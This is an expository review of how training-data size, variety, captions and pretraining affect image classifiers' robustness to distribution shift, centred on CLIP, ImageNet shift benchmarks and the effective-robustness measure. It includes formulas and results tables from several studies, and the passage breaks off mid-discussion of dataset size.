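# How Pretraining and Training Data Diversity Affect Robustness to Distribution Shift

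## What is a distribution shift, and how is robustness to it measured?

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is later tested or used on. Most models lose accuracy when this happens. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of software for detecting diabetic eye disease, which its developers had tuned in the laboratory and which did worse when health workers in Thailand used it in the field. A model is robust to a shift to the extent that it keeps its accuracy.

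For several years, researchers tried to make models robust with special training algorithms, but few helped consistently. Large gains came in 2021 with CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. Researchers have since studied what caused those gains, how much they reflect generalization rather than familiarity with similar pictures, and whether they persist after further training.

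Most of the evidence concerns ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 object classes, with 1.28 million labelled training images. In-distribution (ID) test data come from the same source as the training data, such as ImageNet photographs held back from training, while out-of-distribution (OOD) test data come from a different source.

### How an image classifier learns

*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a classifier that has to tell sea turtles from tortoises. A person would look at the feet and the shell, which is flat in a sea turtle and domed in a tortoise. But people tend to photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, so the background is often enough to guess the label. The background is a spurious feature because it goes with the label in the training data but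 does not determine it. A classifier that relies on blue water will score well on similar photographs but fail on a sea turtle lying on a beach.

Standard training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), adjusts a network's parameters to minimize its average error on the pooled training photographs. This objective does not favour the shell over the water, so the network can use any feature that lowers the average error.

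Domain generalization methods train on images from several known groups, or domains, and aim for good accuracy on a domain absent from training. The PACS benchmark contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. An algorithm might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons of turtles and then be tested on sketches of them. Ideally, it will use features that the training domains share, such as the animal's outline, and ignore those specific to one domain, such as photographic texture. The obvious baseline is standard training, which pools the same images and ignores their domain labels.

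Pretraining trains a network on a large general dataset before any training for the task at hand. Developers can build classifiers for many tasks on the resulting network, called the backbone. Fine-tuning then continues the training on labelled data for one task, such as pictures of turtles and tortoises. End-to-end fine-tuning updates every parameter of the network, whereas a linear probe freezes the backbone and trains only a linear classifier on its features.

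Zero-shot classification uses no labelled examples from the task. The model compares each picture with the written names of the classes and picks the name that fits best. The model must therefore have learned to connect pictures with words during pretraining.

### How CLIP learns and classifies

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). To collect its 400 million image-text pairs, the researchers searched public internet sources for text containing any of 500,000 queries, drawn mainly from common words in the English Wikipedia. They took at most 20,000 pairs per query to keep common subjects from dominating the dataset.

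CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a vector of numbers, the other does the same for a text, and both vectors live in the same space. At each training step the model receives a batch of $N$ pairs and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text. Of the $N^2$ possible pairings, $N$ are real and the remaining $N^2-N$ are false. Training raises the similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of the false ones. With $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of image $i$ and text $j$, and $t$ for a temperature that the model also learns, the contrastive loss is

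$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/t}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}/t}}+\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/t}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}/t}}\right].$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability the model gives to the true caption of image $i$ among all the captions in the batch, and the right-hand fraction is the probability it gives to the true image for caption $i$ among all the images. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step compared the real pairs with roughly a billion false ones. They first tried training the model to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned much more efficiently by matching whole captions to images.

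To classify a picture of a turtle with the finished model, one writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a sea turtle." and "A photo of a tortoise.", and the text network turns each sentence into a vector. The image network turns the picture into a vector too, and the model predicts the class whose sentence vector is closest to it. ImageNet needs 1,000 such sentences. Adding the phrase "A photo of a" to bare class names raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging over 80 different phrasings added another 3.5. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet this way without using any ImageNet labels, matching the original ResNet-50, a widely used image network trained on all 1.28 million labelled images.

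### The ImageNet shift tests

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes synthetic from natural shifts. In a synthetic shift, someone alters existing images by adding noise, blur or simulated fog. In a natural shift, the test images are unmodified but come from another source. Five natural test sets built around the ImageNet classes appear throughout the literature.

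- ImageNetV2 is a replication. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, followed the original collection procedure as closely as they could and gathered 10,000 new photographs.
- ImageNet-Sketch, from Wang and colleagues, consists of sketch-like images that match ImageNet's validation set in categories and scale.
- ImageNet-R, from Hendrycks and colleagues, holds 30,000 renditions (paintings, embroidery, toys, tattoos and so on) of 200 ImageNet classes. The annotators of the original ImageNet had instructions to collect photographs only.
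- ImageNet-A holds 7,500 unmodified images that Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, kept because ResNet-50 models misclassified them. The researchers put human accuracy on them at about 90%.
- ObjectNet holds 50,000 photographs that Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, in *ObjectNet*, commissioned from crowd workers, who posed objects in their own homes with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet, and on those the performance of well-known classifiers fell by 40–45%.

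ImageNetV2 looks the mildest of these and is in some ways the most surprising. Recht and colleagues collected its images from the same website as ImageNet, Flickr, in a similar time frame, and used the same labelling instructions. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points across models spanning a decade, which they attributed to slightly harder images. A later analysis, cited by Hendrycks and colleagues in their ImageNet-R paper, attributes much of the fall to statistical bias in how the images were selected and estimates a corrected drop of 3.6 points. The size of the shift is therefore in dispute, but this matters less for comparing two models on the same images, which is how most robustness research uses the test.

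### Why raw accuracy misleads, and what replaces it

Ranking two models by accuracy on the shifted test is a poor way to compare their robustness, because accuracy there also depends on how good each classifier is overall. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose that one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and another scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate under shift because it is a better classifier overall, but it lost 14 points where the first lost 5.

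The size of the drop is not a safe measure either, because it also varies with ordinary accuracy. Recht and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNetV2 follows accuracy on ImageNet almost exactly along a straight line,

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{V2}} = 1.11\cdot \mathrm{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}} - 20.2,$$

with both accuracies in percent. Since the slope exceeds 1, better models lose somewhat less. Anyone who trains a more accurate network by ordinary means will see the drop shrink, with no change in robustness beyond what the line already predicts.

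Effective robustness takes that line as the zero point. Taori and colleagues define it for a model $f$ as

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)),$$

where $\beta(x)$ is the accuracy under shift that one would expect from an ordinary model with standard accuracy $x$. Researchers obtain $\beta$ by testing many standard models on both test sets and fitting a curve to the results. An ordinary model has $\rho$ close to 0, and a positive $\rho$ means that the model does better under shift than its ordinary accuracy would predict.

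*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that, at 75% accuracy on ImageNet, most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, while CLIP loses about 6. The line above also gives a baseline of about 63%, since $1.11\times 75-20.2\approx 63$. CLIP scores about 69%, so its effective robustness on this test is about $69-63=6$ points.

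The table applies the same calculation to individual models. The accuracies of the five ImageNet-trained networks come from Recht and colleagues, and those of the best zero-shot CLIP model come from *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021). The last two columns are calculated from the fitted line.

| Model | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | Predicted by the line (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
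|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 42.5 | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 62.2 | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 | 65.3 | 65.4 | −0.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 66.7 | +0.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 71.8 | +0.4 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 76.2 | 70.1 | 64.4 | +5.7 |

PNASNet is two points more accurate than CLIP on ImageNetV2, but its accuracy is about what the baseline predicts, while CLIP's is clearly higher than predicted.

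The line in the table is a simplification that is off by 1.5 points for AlexNet and would predict negative accuracy for models below about 18% on ImageNet. Most studies therefore fit the line after a logit transformation, $\mathrm{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) gives the resulting baseline as $\mathrm{logit}(\beta(x))=w\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+b$, with $w$ and $b$ fitted to the standard models.

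This approach depends on ordinary models lying on a line, which they often do. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found strong correlations between ID and OOD accuracy on variants of ImageNet and of the smaller CIFAR-10 image set, on satellite images and on wildlife photographs, regardless of architecture, training set size or length of training. The correlation was weaker for some synthetic corruptions and for a dataset of tissue images. On ImageNet-A the line has a kink because of how Hendrycks and colleagues chose the images. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 score near chance, and above that accuracy each extra percentage point on ImageNet brings at least eight on ImageNet-A. A baseline fitted to ordinary models means little if the relation reverses, so that models with better ID accuracy do worse out of distribution. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu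 and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data together with irrelevant "nuisance" features can cause this reversal.

CLIP was not trained on ImageNet, so ImageNet is only loosely an "in-distribution" test for it. Shi and colleagues argue that the choice of in-distribution test set can change conclusions about robustness.

A useless method can also raise effective robustness, $\rho$, if it lowers accuracy on both tests but lowers it less on the shifted one. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, the change in accuracy under shift that a method brings to a given model. They found this problem with adversarial training, which trains a model on images with small worst-case changes to the pixels. On a test of near-identical video frames, adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but for ResNet-50 models the method cut accuracy under that shift by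 8.5 points on average.

### The puzzle

Using this measure, Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, and 86 of the models used an explicit robustness method. These methods worked on synthetic shifts but gave little or no consistent gain on natural ones. Success on one kind of shift hardly predicted success on the other. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small and uneven. In the best case, it cut the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. One network trained on 300 million images showed no gain.

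Robustness methods help on some natural shifts, but not consistently. Hendrycks and colleagues found that heavy data augmentation, which distorts the training images in many ways, reduced a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%, while its error on ordinary photographs of the same classes stayed at about 8%. They count this as clear evidence that robustness methods can help on natural shifts. But when they tested classifiers trained on North American shopfronts on French ones, error rates roughly doubled whichever augmentation they used, and they too concluded that no method they had evaluated helped consistently.

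CLIP came out the following year. Radford and colleagues reported that every zero-shot CLIP model had much higher effective robustness than existing ImageNet models, and that CLIP shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on seven natural shifts by up to 75%. On ImageNet-R the contrast is stark. A ResNet-50, with about the same ImageNet accuracy as the best CLIP model, gets 36% of the renditions right, and CLIP gets 89%. (Drawings and paintings are common on the web and were unwelcome in ImageNet, so part of that difference may come from what CLIP had already seen.)

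The researchers then fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's labelled training images. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain they equate with about three years of progress, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, the test most like ImageNet, and fell on the other four tests listed above, by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R. Nearly all of the effective robustness disappeared, though the underlying image network was unchanged.

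Radford and colleagues said they could not confidently explain CLIP's robustness. CLIP differed from earlier models in the size and variety of its training data, its use of captions and its zero-shot classifier, and their experiments did not separate the effects of these differences.

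## What made CLIP more robust than earlier image models?

Fang and colleagues investigated which of CLIP's differences from earlier models made it robust. Radford and colleagues had already found that the network's architecture and size did not affect CLIP's robustness, which left five candidate causes.

- Training set size. Earlier work had covered this. Taori, Miller and their colleagues had trained models on random subsets of a dataset, and this changed accuracy but not effective robustness.
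- Training distribution, meaning which images the dataset contains. Fang and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on a much less selective collection of Flickr pictures.
- Language supervision in training. They trained the same image network on the same photographs, with captions in one case and class labels in the other.
- Text prompts at test time. They took a finished CLIP model and varied the sentences it uses to classify.
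- The contrastive loss. They tested models that had learned from ImageNet pictures by other contrastive methods, without text.

They concluded that the training distribution explains almost all of CLIP's robustness and that the other four factors contribute little or nothing.

### Captions and class labels on the same photographs

A fair test of how captions affect robustness needs images with both captions and class labels. ImageNet comes without text, but many of its images are from Flickr, where photographers add titles, descriptions and tags. To build ImageNet-Captions, Fang and colleagues started from the 14.2 million image addresses in a 2011 release of the full ImageNet, kept the Flickr images in the 1,000 standard classes, and fetched their original text. After they removed images outside the standard training set and text containing profanity, 463,622 images remained, a little over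 a third of ImageNet's training images.

The captions are whatever people happened to write. A photograph labelled "payphone" is titled "A Phone Call at Night", and one labelled "drake" is titled "Reflected Duck". Still, the class name appears somewhere in the title, description or tags for 94% of the images.

The researchers trained one ResNet-50 on the image-text pairs with CLIP's contrastive loss and another as an ordinary classifier on the labels. When both used all the images, the classifier was far more accurate on ImageNet (48.7% against 31.5%), so a direct comparison is not very informative about robustness. But they also trained classifiers on random fractions of the images, and two of these came close to the contrastive model's ImageNet accuracy.

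| Training on ImageNet-Captions | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, all images | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Labels, 30% of images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Labels, 40% of images | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Labels, all images | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |

Captions brought no consistent gain under distribution shift when models had similar ImageNet accuracy. The caption model's accuracy is between those of the two classifiers on ImageNet, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R. It does slightly worse than both on sketches and slightly better than both on ObjectNet.

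Half a million captions may be too few to teach the text network much, so Fang and colleagues took the text network from OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned from 400 million pairs, froze it, and trained a new image network against it on ImageNet-Captions. Accuracy on ImageNet rose to 38.3%, but the model stayed on the same trend line as the others, so it gained no extra robustness. They also replaced the Flickr text with template sentences such as "A photo of a payphone". This raised ImageNet accuracy to 50.5%, close to the label classifier's 48.7%, but again added no robustness. A caption that only names the class works much like a label, and at this scale the other text people write with their pictures seems to hinder training.

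### Training on less selective images

The researchers changed the images instead, using YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million Flickr pictures filtered only for having an English title or description. A CLIP model trained on this set has higher effective robustness than ImageNet models. Fang and colleagues asked whether they could get the same result from the pictures with almost no use of the text.

They took a network that other researchers had pretrained on the YFCC-15M images with SimCLR, a contrastive method that needs no captions. SimCLR makes two distorted copies of each picture and trains the network to give them similar vectors, and to give copies of different pictures different vectors. They then searched each picture's title and description for the names of ImageNet classes and their synonyms, kept only the pictures whose text named exactly one class, and used that class as the label.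 This crude procedure labelled 1.69 million pictures, or 11.4% of the set, and they fine-tuned the network on these as an ordinary classifier.

The CLIP model scored 37.9% on ImageNet and 19.9% on average under shift. The classifier scored 35.7% and 18.8%. Both did better under shift than ImageNet training would predict. The label classifier trained on 60% of ImageNet-Captions is more accurate on ImageNet, at 41.2%, yet its average over the four shifted tests in the table above is 17.0%, or 14.2% with ImageNet-A included. (That classifier is a ResNet-50 and the YFCC models are vision transformers, a newer type of network, but architecture made no difference to robustness in the tests by Radford and colleagues.)

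Most of the classifier's ability came from the unlabelled images. Training from scratch on the labelled images gave no more than 5.7% accuracy on ImageNet. The text also contributed something, since the labels came from it. According to Fang and colleagues, language helps indirectly, because captions make it easy to assemble a varied training set without having to annotate the images consistently.

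### Prompts and the contrastive loss

The prompt test covered over a hundred combinations of sentence templates and class names on a trained CLIP model. Some used the original templates, some the bare class name, and some surrounded the class name with random words. The choice of prompt greatly affected accuracy. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate, and mixing the model's answers with random guesses produces the same rise. Random guessing over 1,000 classes is right 0.1% of the time on either test, so its accuracy does not fall under shift. If the best CLIP model, with 76.2% on ImageNet and 70.1% on ImageNetV2, answered at random half the time, it would score about 38% and 35%, which halves the gap without improving the model.

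Pretraining on ImageNet with several image-only contrastive methods (SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV) gave little or no effective robustness. MAE, a non-contrastive method that trains the network to fill in hidden parts of an image, produced models that were more robust than these but still much less robust than CLIP. Fang and colleagues did not determine why.

A later benchmark, *CNS-Bench* (2025), suggests that the training objective may matter somewhat among models trained on the same data, even if it cannot explain the robustness gap between those models and CLIP. The benchmark compares networks of the same architecture under shifts of gradually increasing strength. On the same training data, image-only pretraining followed by fine-tuning produced more robust models than supervised training did, and it improved robustness more than supervised training on a bigger dataset did. The image-only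 methods included MAE and MoCo v3, which is contrastive.

### Limits of the 2022 experiments

The models in these experiments are weak, with the two main ones scoring 31.5% and 37.9% on ImageNet, about half of what the best CLIP model reaches. When accuracy is this low, scores on a shifted test can be too close to zero to show differences between models. The caption model gets 2.7% of sketches right, and every model trained on ImageNet-Captions gets under 4% on ImageNet-A. The experiments would therefore have missed any effect of language that appears only in accurate models.

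The training sets are also small, and the effect of captions can depend on dataset size. *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues, 2022) compares CLIP with SimCLR, using identical training images, the same image network and the same image distortions. A linear probe was then trained on each model's features for a dozen other classification tasks. Captions hurt on small datasets and helped on larger ones. On YFCC, where the captions are uncurated Flickr text, the crossover came at roughly 500,000 images. ImageNet-Captions also has Flickr text and slightly fewer images than that, so the experiment may have tested captions at a size where they help least. The YFCC-15M experiment used far more images than the crossover point.

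The training distributions of ImageNet and YFCC-15M differ in several ways. ImageNet consists of photographs that annotators checked against 1,000 class names. YFCC-15M contains whatever pictures people posted with an English title, including many subjects outside those classes. Its coverage of the classes is also very uneven. The labelling procedure matched 280,351 pictures to one ImageNet class, one picture to another, and none to 47 classes. Much of ImageNet came from Flickr, as YFCC-15M did, so the website itself probably does not explain the difference in robustness. Fang and colleagues did not vary any of these properties separately. They call the distribution that produced more robust models "more diverse" without measuring diversity, and their experiments cannot show whether the robustness came from variety or from a greater share of pictures that resemble the shifted tests.

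The prompt test also only partly tests whether using text at test time made CLIP robust. It changed the wording of the text, but CLIP always built the classifier from text. Radford and colleagues had found that replacing this classifier with one fitted to ImageNet's labels removed nearly all of the effective robustness. The YFCC classifier kept its robustness without a text network, but it learned its classes from web images. One explanation consistent with these results is that robustness depends on the images used to fit the final classifier as well as those used for pretraining. If so, text at test time would help mainly by avoiding the need to fit a classifier to ImageNet.

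### The case for language supervision

Santurkar and colleagues found that captions helped once the dataset was large enough, and that training SimCLR on extra images did not close its gap with CLIP. The quality of the text mattered a great deal. One image-caption pair from COCO, a set of about 120,000 images with careful descriptions by paid annotators, was as useful for training as about five from YFCC. With 100,000 YFCC images, CLIP did worse than SimCLR. After a captioning model rewrote the text for those images, CLIP did as well as it did with COCO.

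However, each of the dozen tasks comes with its own labelled training data, so the average accuracy across them measures how useful the features are for new tasks. Effective robustness concerns how much accuracy a fixed classifier keeps when its test images change.

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) give language a larger role in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* Web data are long-tailed, with a few very common classes and many rare ones. The researchers found that accuracy on a class was less closely related to its number of training images for CLIP than for ordinary classifiers, so CLIP was less biased towards common classes. Models trained on ImageNet-Captions became less biased and more accurate as the captions grew more descriptive. A CLIP model trained on YFCC-15M correctly classified 48% of pictures of the kuvasz, a dog breed, although the researchers' search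 had found no training caption that named it.

But resistance to class imbalance is a different property from robustness to distribution shift, which Wen and colleagues attribute to CLIP's varied training data. They also traced part of CLIP's resistance to imbalance to the number of classes it compares at each training step, rather than to text. An ordinary classifier chooses among all 1,000 classes at every step. CLIP compares each image only with the captions in the current batch, and a batch of 1,024 pairs from ImageNet-Captions covers only about 600 classes, so in many steps a rare class does not compete with most of the common ones. When they trained an ordinary classifier on a random selection of classes at each step, its bias fell to about that of a CLIP model trained on template captions.

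A CLIP model trained from scratch on ImageNet-Captions also failed on classes with one training image or none. An ordinary classifier could match a CLIP model with a pretrained text network on these classes, but only by combining random selection of classes with fixed class vectors taken from that text network. So text does help with classes that the training images hardly show, because it supplies information about them.

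*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that adding language to supervised training on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, improved results on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Ordinary accuracy on TinyImageNet improved too, so the gains under shift do not establish effective robustness. The models were also small.

### Image-only models trained on web-scale data

In 2022 the leading image-only models had been trained on far fewer and less varied images than CLIP, so it was unclear whether they lagged behind it because they lacked text or because of their training data. Researchers have since trained image-only models on billions of web images, and the results support the claim that robust features do not require text. It is harder to say whether text adds to effective robustness at this scale, because the comparisons that hold the data fixed mostly measure other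 properties.

*Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) is the largest controlled comparison of image-text and image-only training. Fan, Tong and colleagues trained CLIP models on two billion image-text pairs from MetaCLIP, an open reconstruction of CLIP's data, and trained image-only models on the same images without the text. The image-only models, called Web-DINO, use DINOv2, which trains a network to produce matching outputs for different views of the same image. Both kinds of model ranged from one to seven billion parameters.

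The main test was visual question answering, in which a language model receives the image network's output and answers questions about the picture. CLIP stopped improving at around three billion parameters, while Web-DINO kept improving and overtook it on average at five billion. With a linear probe on ImageNet, the best Web-DINO model scored 86.5% and the largest public MetaCLIP model 86.4%.

The choice of training images mattered more than whether they came with text, even on tasks where one would expect text to be essential. Fan and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter Web-DINO on only the 1.3% of pictures that showed charts, tables or documents. It scored 40.4% on questions about charts and written text, compared with 26.8% for the same model trained on all the pictures and 36.1% for a CLIP model of the same size. However, the filtering also made the training images more like the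 test images. When Fan and colleagues pretrained image-only models on ImageNet alone, larger models did no better than smaller ones, which agrees with the 2022 finding that ImageNet is the limiting factor.

*Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained CLIP and DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, on the same ten million web images with the same architecture, then fitted linear probes. CLIP scored 65.8% on ImageNet and 53.0% on ImageNetV2, a shifted version of the test, while DINO scored 66.4% and 53.5%. CLIP was clearly better at telling similar things apart, such as car models, where it scored 74.7% to DINO's 54.1%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the scale of the data governs robustness and that language helps with fine distinctions. Ludwig Schmidt is an author of both this study and the one by Fang and colleagues.

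Their results support a weaker conclusion. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted to ordinary ImageNet models predicts 52.8% on ImageNetV2 for the CLIP model and 53.5% for the DINO model. Both models scored within 0.2 points of these predictions, so neither has any effective robustness on this test. Both probes were fitted to ImageNet, which had largely removed effective robustness before the experiment compared the two methods.

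Among the largest models, *DINOv3* (2025), which introduces an image-only model with seven billion parameters, reports linear probes on all five natural shifts.

| Model | Trained with text? | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE | Yes | 89.3 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 89.0 | 80.2 |
| SigLIP 2 | Yes | 89.1 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 84.6 | 78.6 |
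| EVA-CLIP | Yes | 87.9 | 79.3 | 85.2 | 64.0 | 81.6 | 71.9 |
| DINOv3 | No | 88.4 | 81.4 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 86.9 | 79.0 |
| DINOv2 | No | 87.3 | 79.5 | 81.1 | 65.4 | 81.7 | 66.4 |
| Web-DINO | No | 85.9 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 64.0 | 71.6 | 69.7 |

DINOv3 comes within about two points of the best text-trained model on every test and beats EVA-CLIP on all of them. A model can therefore reach this level of accuracy under shift without training on captions. The models differ in training data, size and method, so the table cannot isolate the effect of text. Web-DINO's results also cast some doubt on the idea that web images suffice. It learned from the same kind of web images as CLIP, yet it trails DINOv3 by more than 15 points on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, compared with only 2.5 on ImageNet. Either the training recipe matters more than the 2022 experiments suggested, or the two sets of images differ in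 ways that matter for these tests.

A direct test at scale would have to avoid fitting the classifier to ImageNet. Image-only models have no text network for zero-shot classification, and Fan and colleagues did not study the available ways of adding one. The classifier could instead be fitted to some of the web pictures, labeled by searching their captions for class names, as in the 2022 YFCC procedure. Doing this for Web-DINO and for a CLIP model trained on the same two billion pictures would show whether the near tie at 15 million images persists.

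## Does the size of the training set matter, or its variety?

Fang and colleagues traced CLIP's robustness to its training distribution, which they called diverse, but that word covers several properties. A training set can be large, include many classes or concepts, draw on many styles and sources, and be close to the target task. In web data these tend to increase together, since a bigger crawl usually brings in more subjects and more pictures that happen to resemble the test images. Later experiments varied these properties more or less separately.

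### Mixing sources

Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (*Quality Not Quantity*, 2022) compared six sources of captioned images: Flickr (YFCC), two collections from general web pages (LAION and Conceptual Captions), Reddit (RedCaps), Wikipedia (WIT) and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. They trained CLIP models with the same ResNet-50 image network on 5 to 15 million pairs from each source, then tested them zero-shot on ImageNet and four variants of it with natural distribution shifts.

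No source was the most robust on every test set. Shutterstock did best on sketches and RedCaps had the most effective robustness on ObjectNet, while LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock were well ahead of the rest on ImageNet-R. On ImageNetV2 all six sources produced the same trend line, perhaps because its pictures are so similar in style to ImageNet's.

The researchers then trained on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION to see whether a mixture would combine the strengths of its sources. The mixture's trend line fell between those of the two sources, and changing the proportions moved it smoothly from one to the other. Doubling the training set by using all 30 million pairs did not move the line. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that mixing dilutes the robustness of the best source, and that sampling at random from every available source does not make a better dataset.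 However, a mixture does better than its weaker source on each shift, which helps a developer who does not know which shift to expect.

They also give a simplified mathematical model of why the number of images leaves effective robustness alone. Each image is a vector $x=y\theta+\text{noise}$, where $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ for the two classes and $\theta$ is the direction that separates the classes in the training data. A classifier that learns from $n$ images recovers $\theta$ plus an error that shrinks as $n$ grows. The ID and OOD test sets have their own directions, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and their own signal-to-noise ratios, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, which express how hard their images are. When the number of dimensions $d$ is large, accuracy on test set $i$ is

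$$\mathrm{acc}_i=\Phi\left(\cos(\theta_i,\theta)\,\rho_i\cdot\frac{\rho}{\xi}\sqrt{\frac{n}{d}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\rho$ is the signal-to-noise ratio of the training data and $\xi$ captures the randomness of the training algorithm. Everything after the dot is the same for both test sets, so it cancels in the ratio:

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2)}{\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1)}=\frac{\cos(\theta_2,\theta)\,\rho_2}{\cos(\theta_1,\theta)\,\rho_1}.$$

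The right-hand side is the slope of the trend line, and it does not contain $n$. Adding images moves a model up the line, but the slope changes only when the content of the training data, $\theta$, changes. Pooling two datasets averages their directions, weighted by size, so the resulting slope falls between theirs. The CLIP experiments matched these predictions, although real networks are not linear classifiers with two classes.

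The dilution finding applies to pooled data, and other ways of combining data can do better. In *MixDiff*, Bafghi, Harilal and colleagues (2025) replaced one of the two distorted copies of each picture used in image-only pretraining with a version from an image generator. Models trained only on generated images did worse than models trained on real ones, but combining the two gave more robust features.

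Variety can help on some shifts and hurt on others. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) compares driving models trained in one, two or three environments. Accuracy in one urban condition rose from 60.6% with one training environment to 70.1% with two. In another condition, it fell from 99.1% with one to 94.1% with three.

### Pretraining before fine-tuning

Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, asked how pretraining data affect a model after fine-tuning. Their task was iWildCam, in which a model identifies 182 animal species in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. The ID test uses pictures from the training cameras taken on different days, and the OOD test uses pictures from other cameras. They chose this task because Miller and colleagues had found that ImageNet pretraining improved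 robustness more on iWildCam than on any other shift they tried.

Models trained from scratch on the 129,809 wildlife pictures lie on one trend line, and models pretrained on ImageNet lie on a higher one. Ramanujan and colleagues varied the pretraining data in several ways, fine-tuned on the same wildlife pictures each time, and checked where the new models fell relative to the two lines.

| What they varied | Comparison | Effect on effective robustness |
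|---|---|---|
| Number of images | 5,000 to 150,000 images, or the full dataset | Rises with quantity; 25,000 images already help, 5,000 do not |
| Fineness of labels | ImageNet's 1,000 classes merged into 232, 85, 37, 17 or 5 | Falls slightly at 232 and again at 17; even 5 classes beat no pretraining |
| Classes or images per class | Four times as many of one or the other, with 60,000 or 300,000 images in total | None |
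| Variety within a class | 4, 8 or 12 subclasses in each of 16 broad classes | None |
| Closeness of subject | About 600,000 images of animals or of objects | None, though animals give slightly better scores |
| Source | ImageNet, wildlife photographs from iNaturalist, generated images, fractal patterns | The two photographic sources are equal; generated images match them at 150,000 but lag slightly at 1.2 million; fractals help much less |

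Ramanujan and colleagues conclude that the quantity of data matters most, followed by how fine-grained the labels are. Surprisingly, pictures of objects prepared a model for wildlife as well as pictures of animals did. The researchers suggest that any sufficiently varied set of classes teaches a network useful invariances, and that beyond some level of variety, matching the classes more closely to the task adds little. The result for fractals shows, however, that the images need to look natural.

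Ramanujan and colleagues also found that the size of a training set does not change effective robustness, which seems to conflict with this result. They trained CLIP models on 10, 50 and 100 million image-text pairs from LAION and tested them zero-shot. All three sizes gave about the same trend line on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch.

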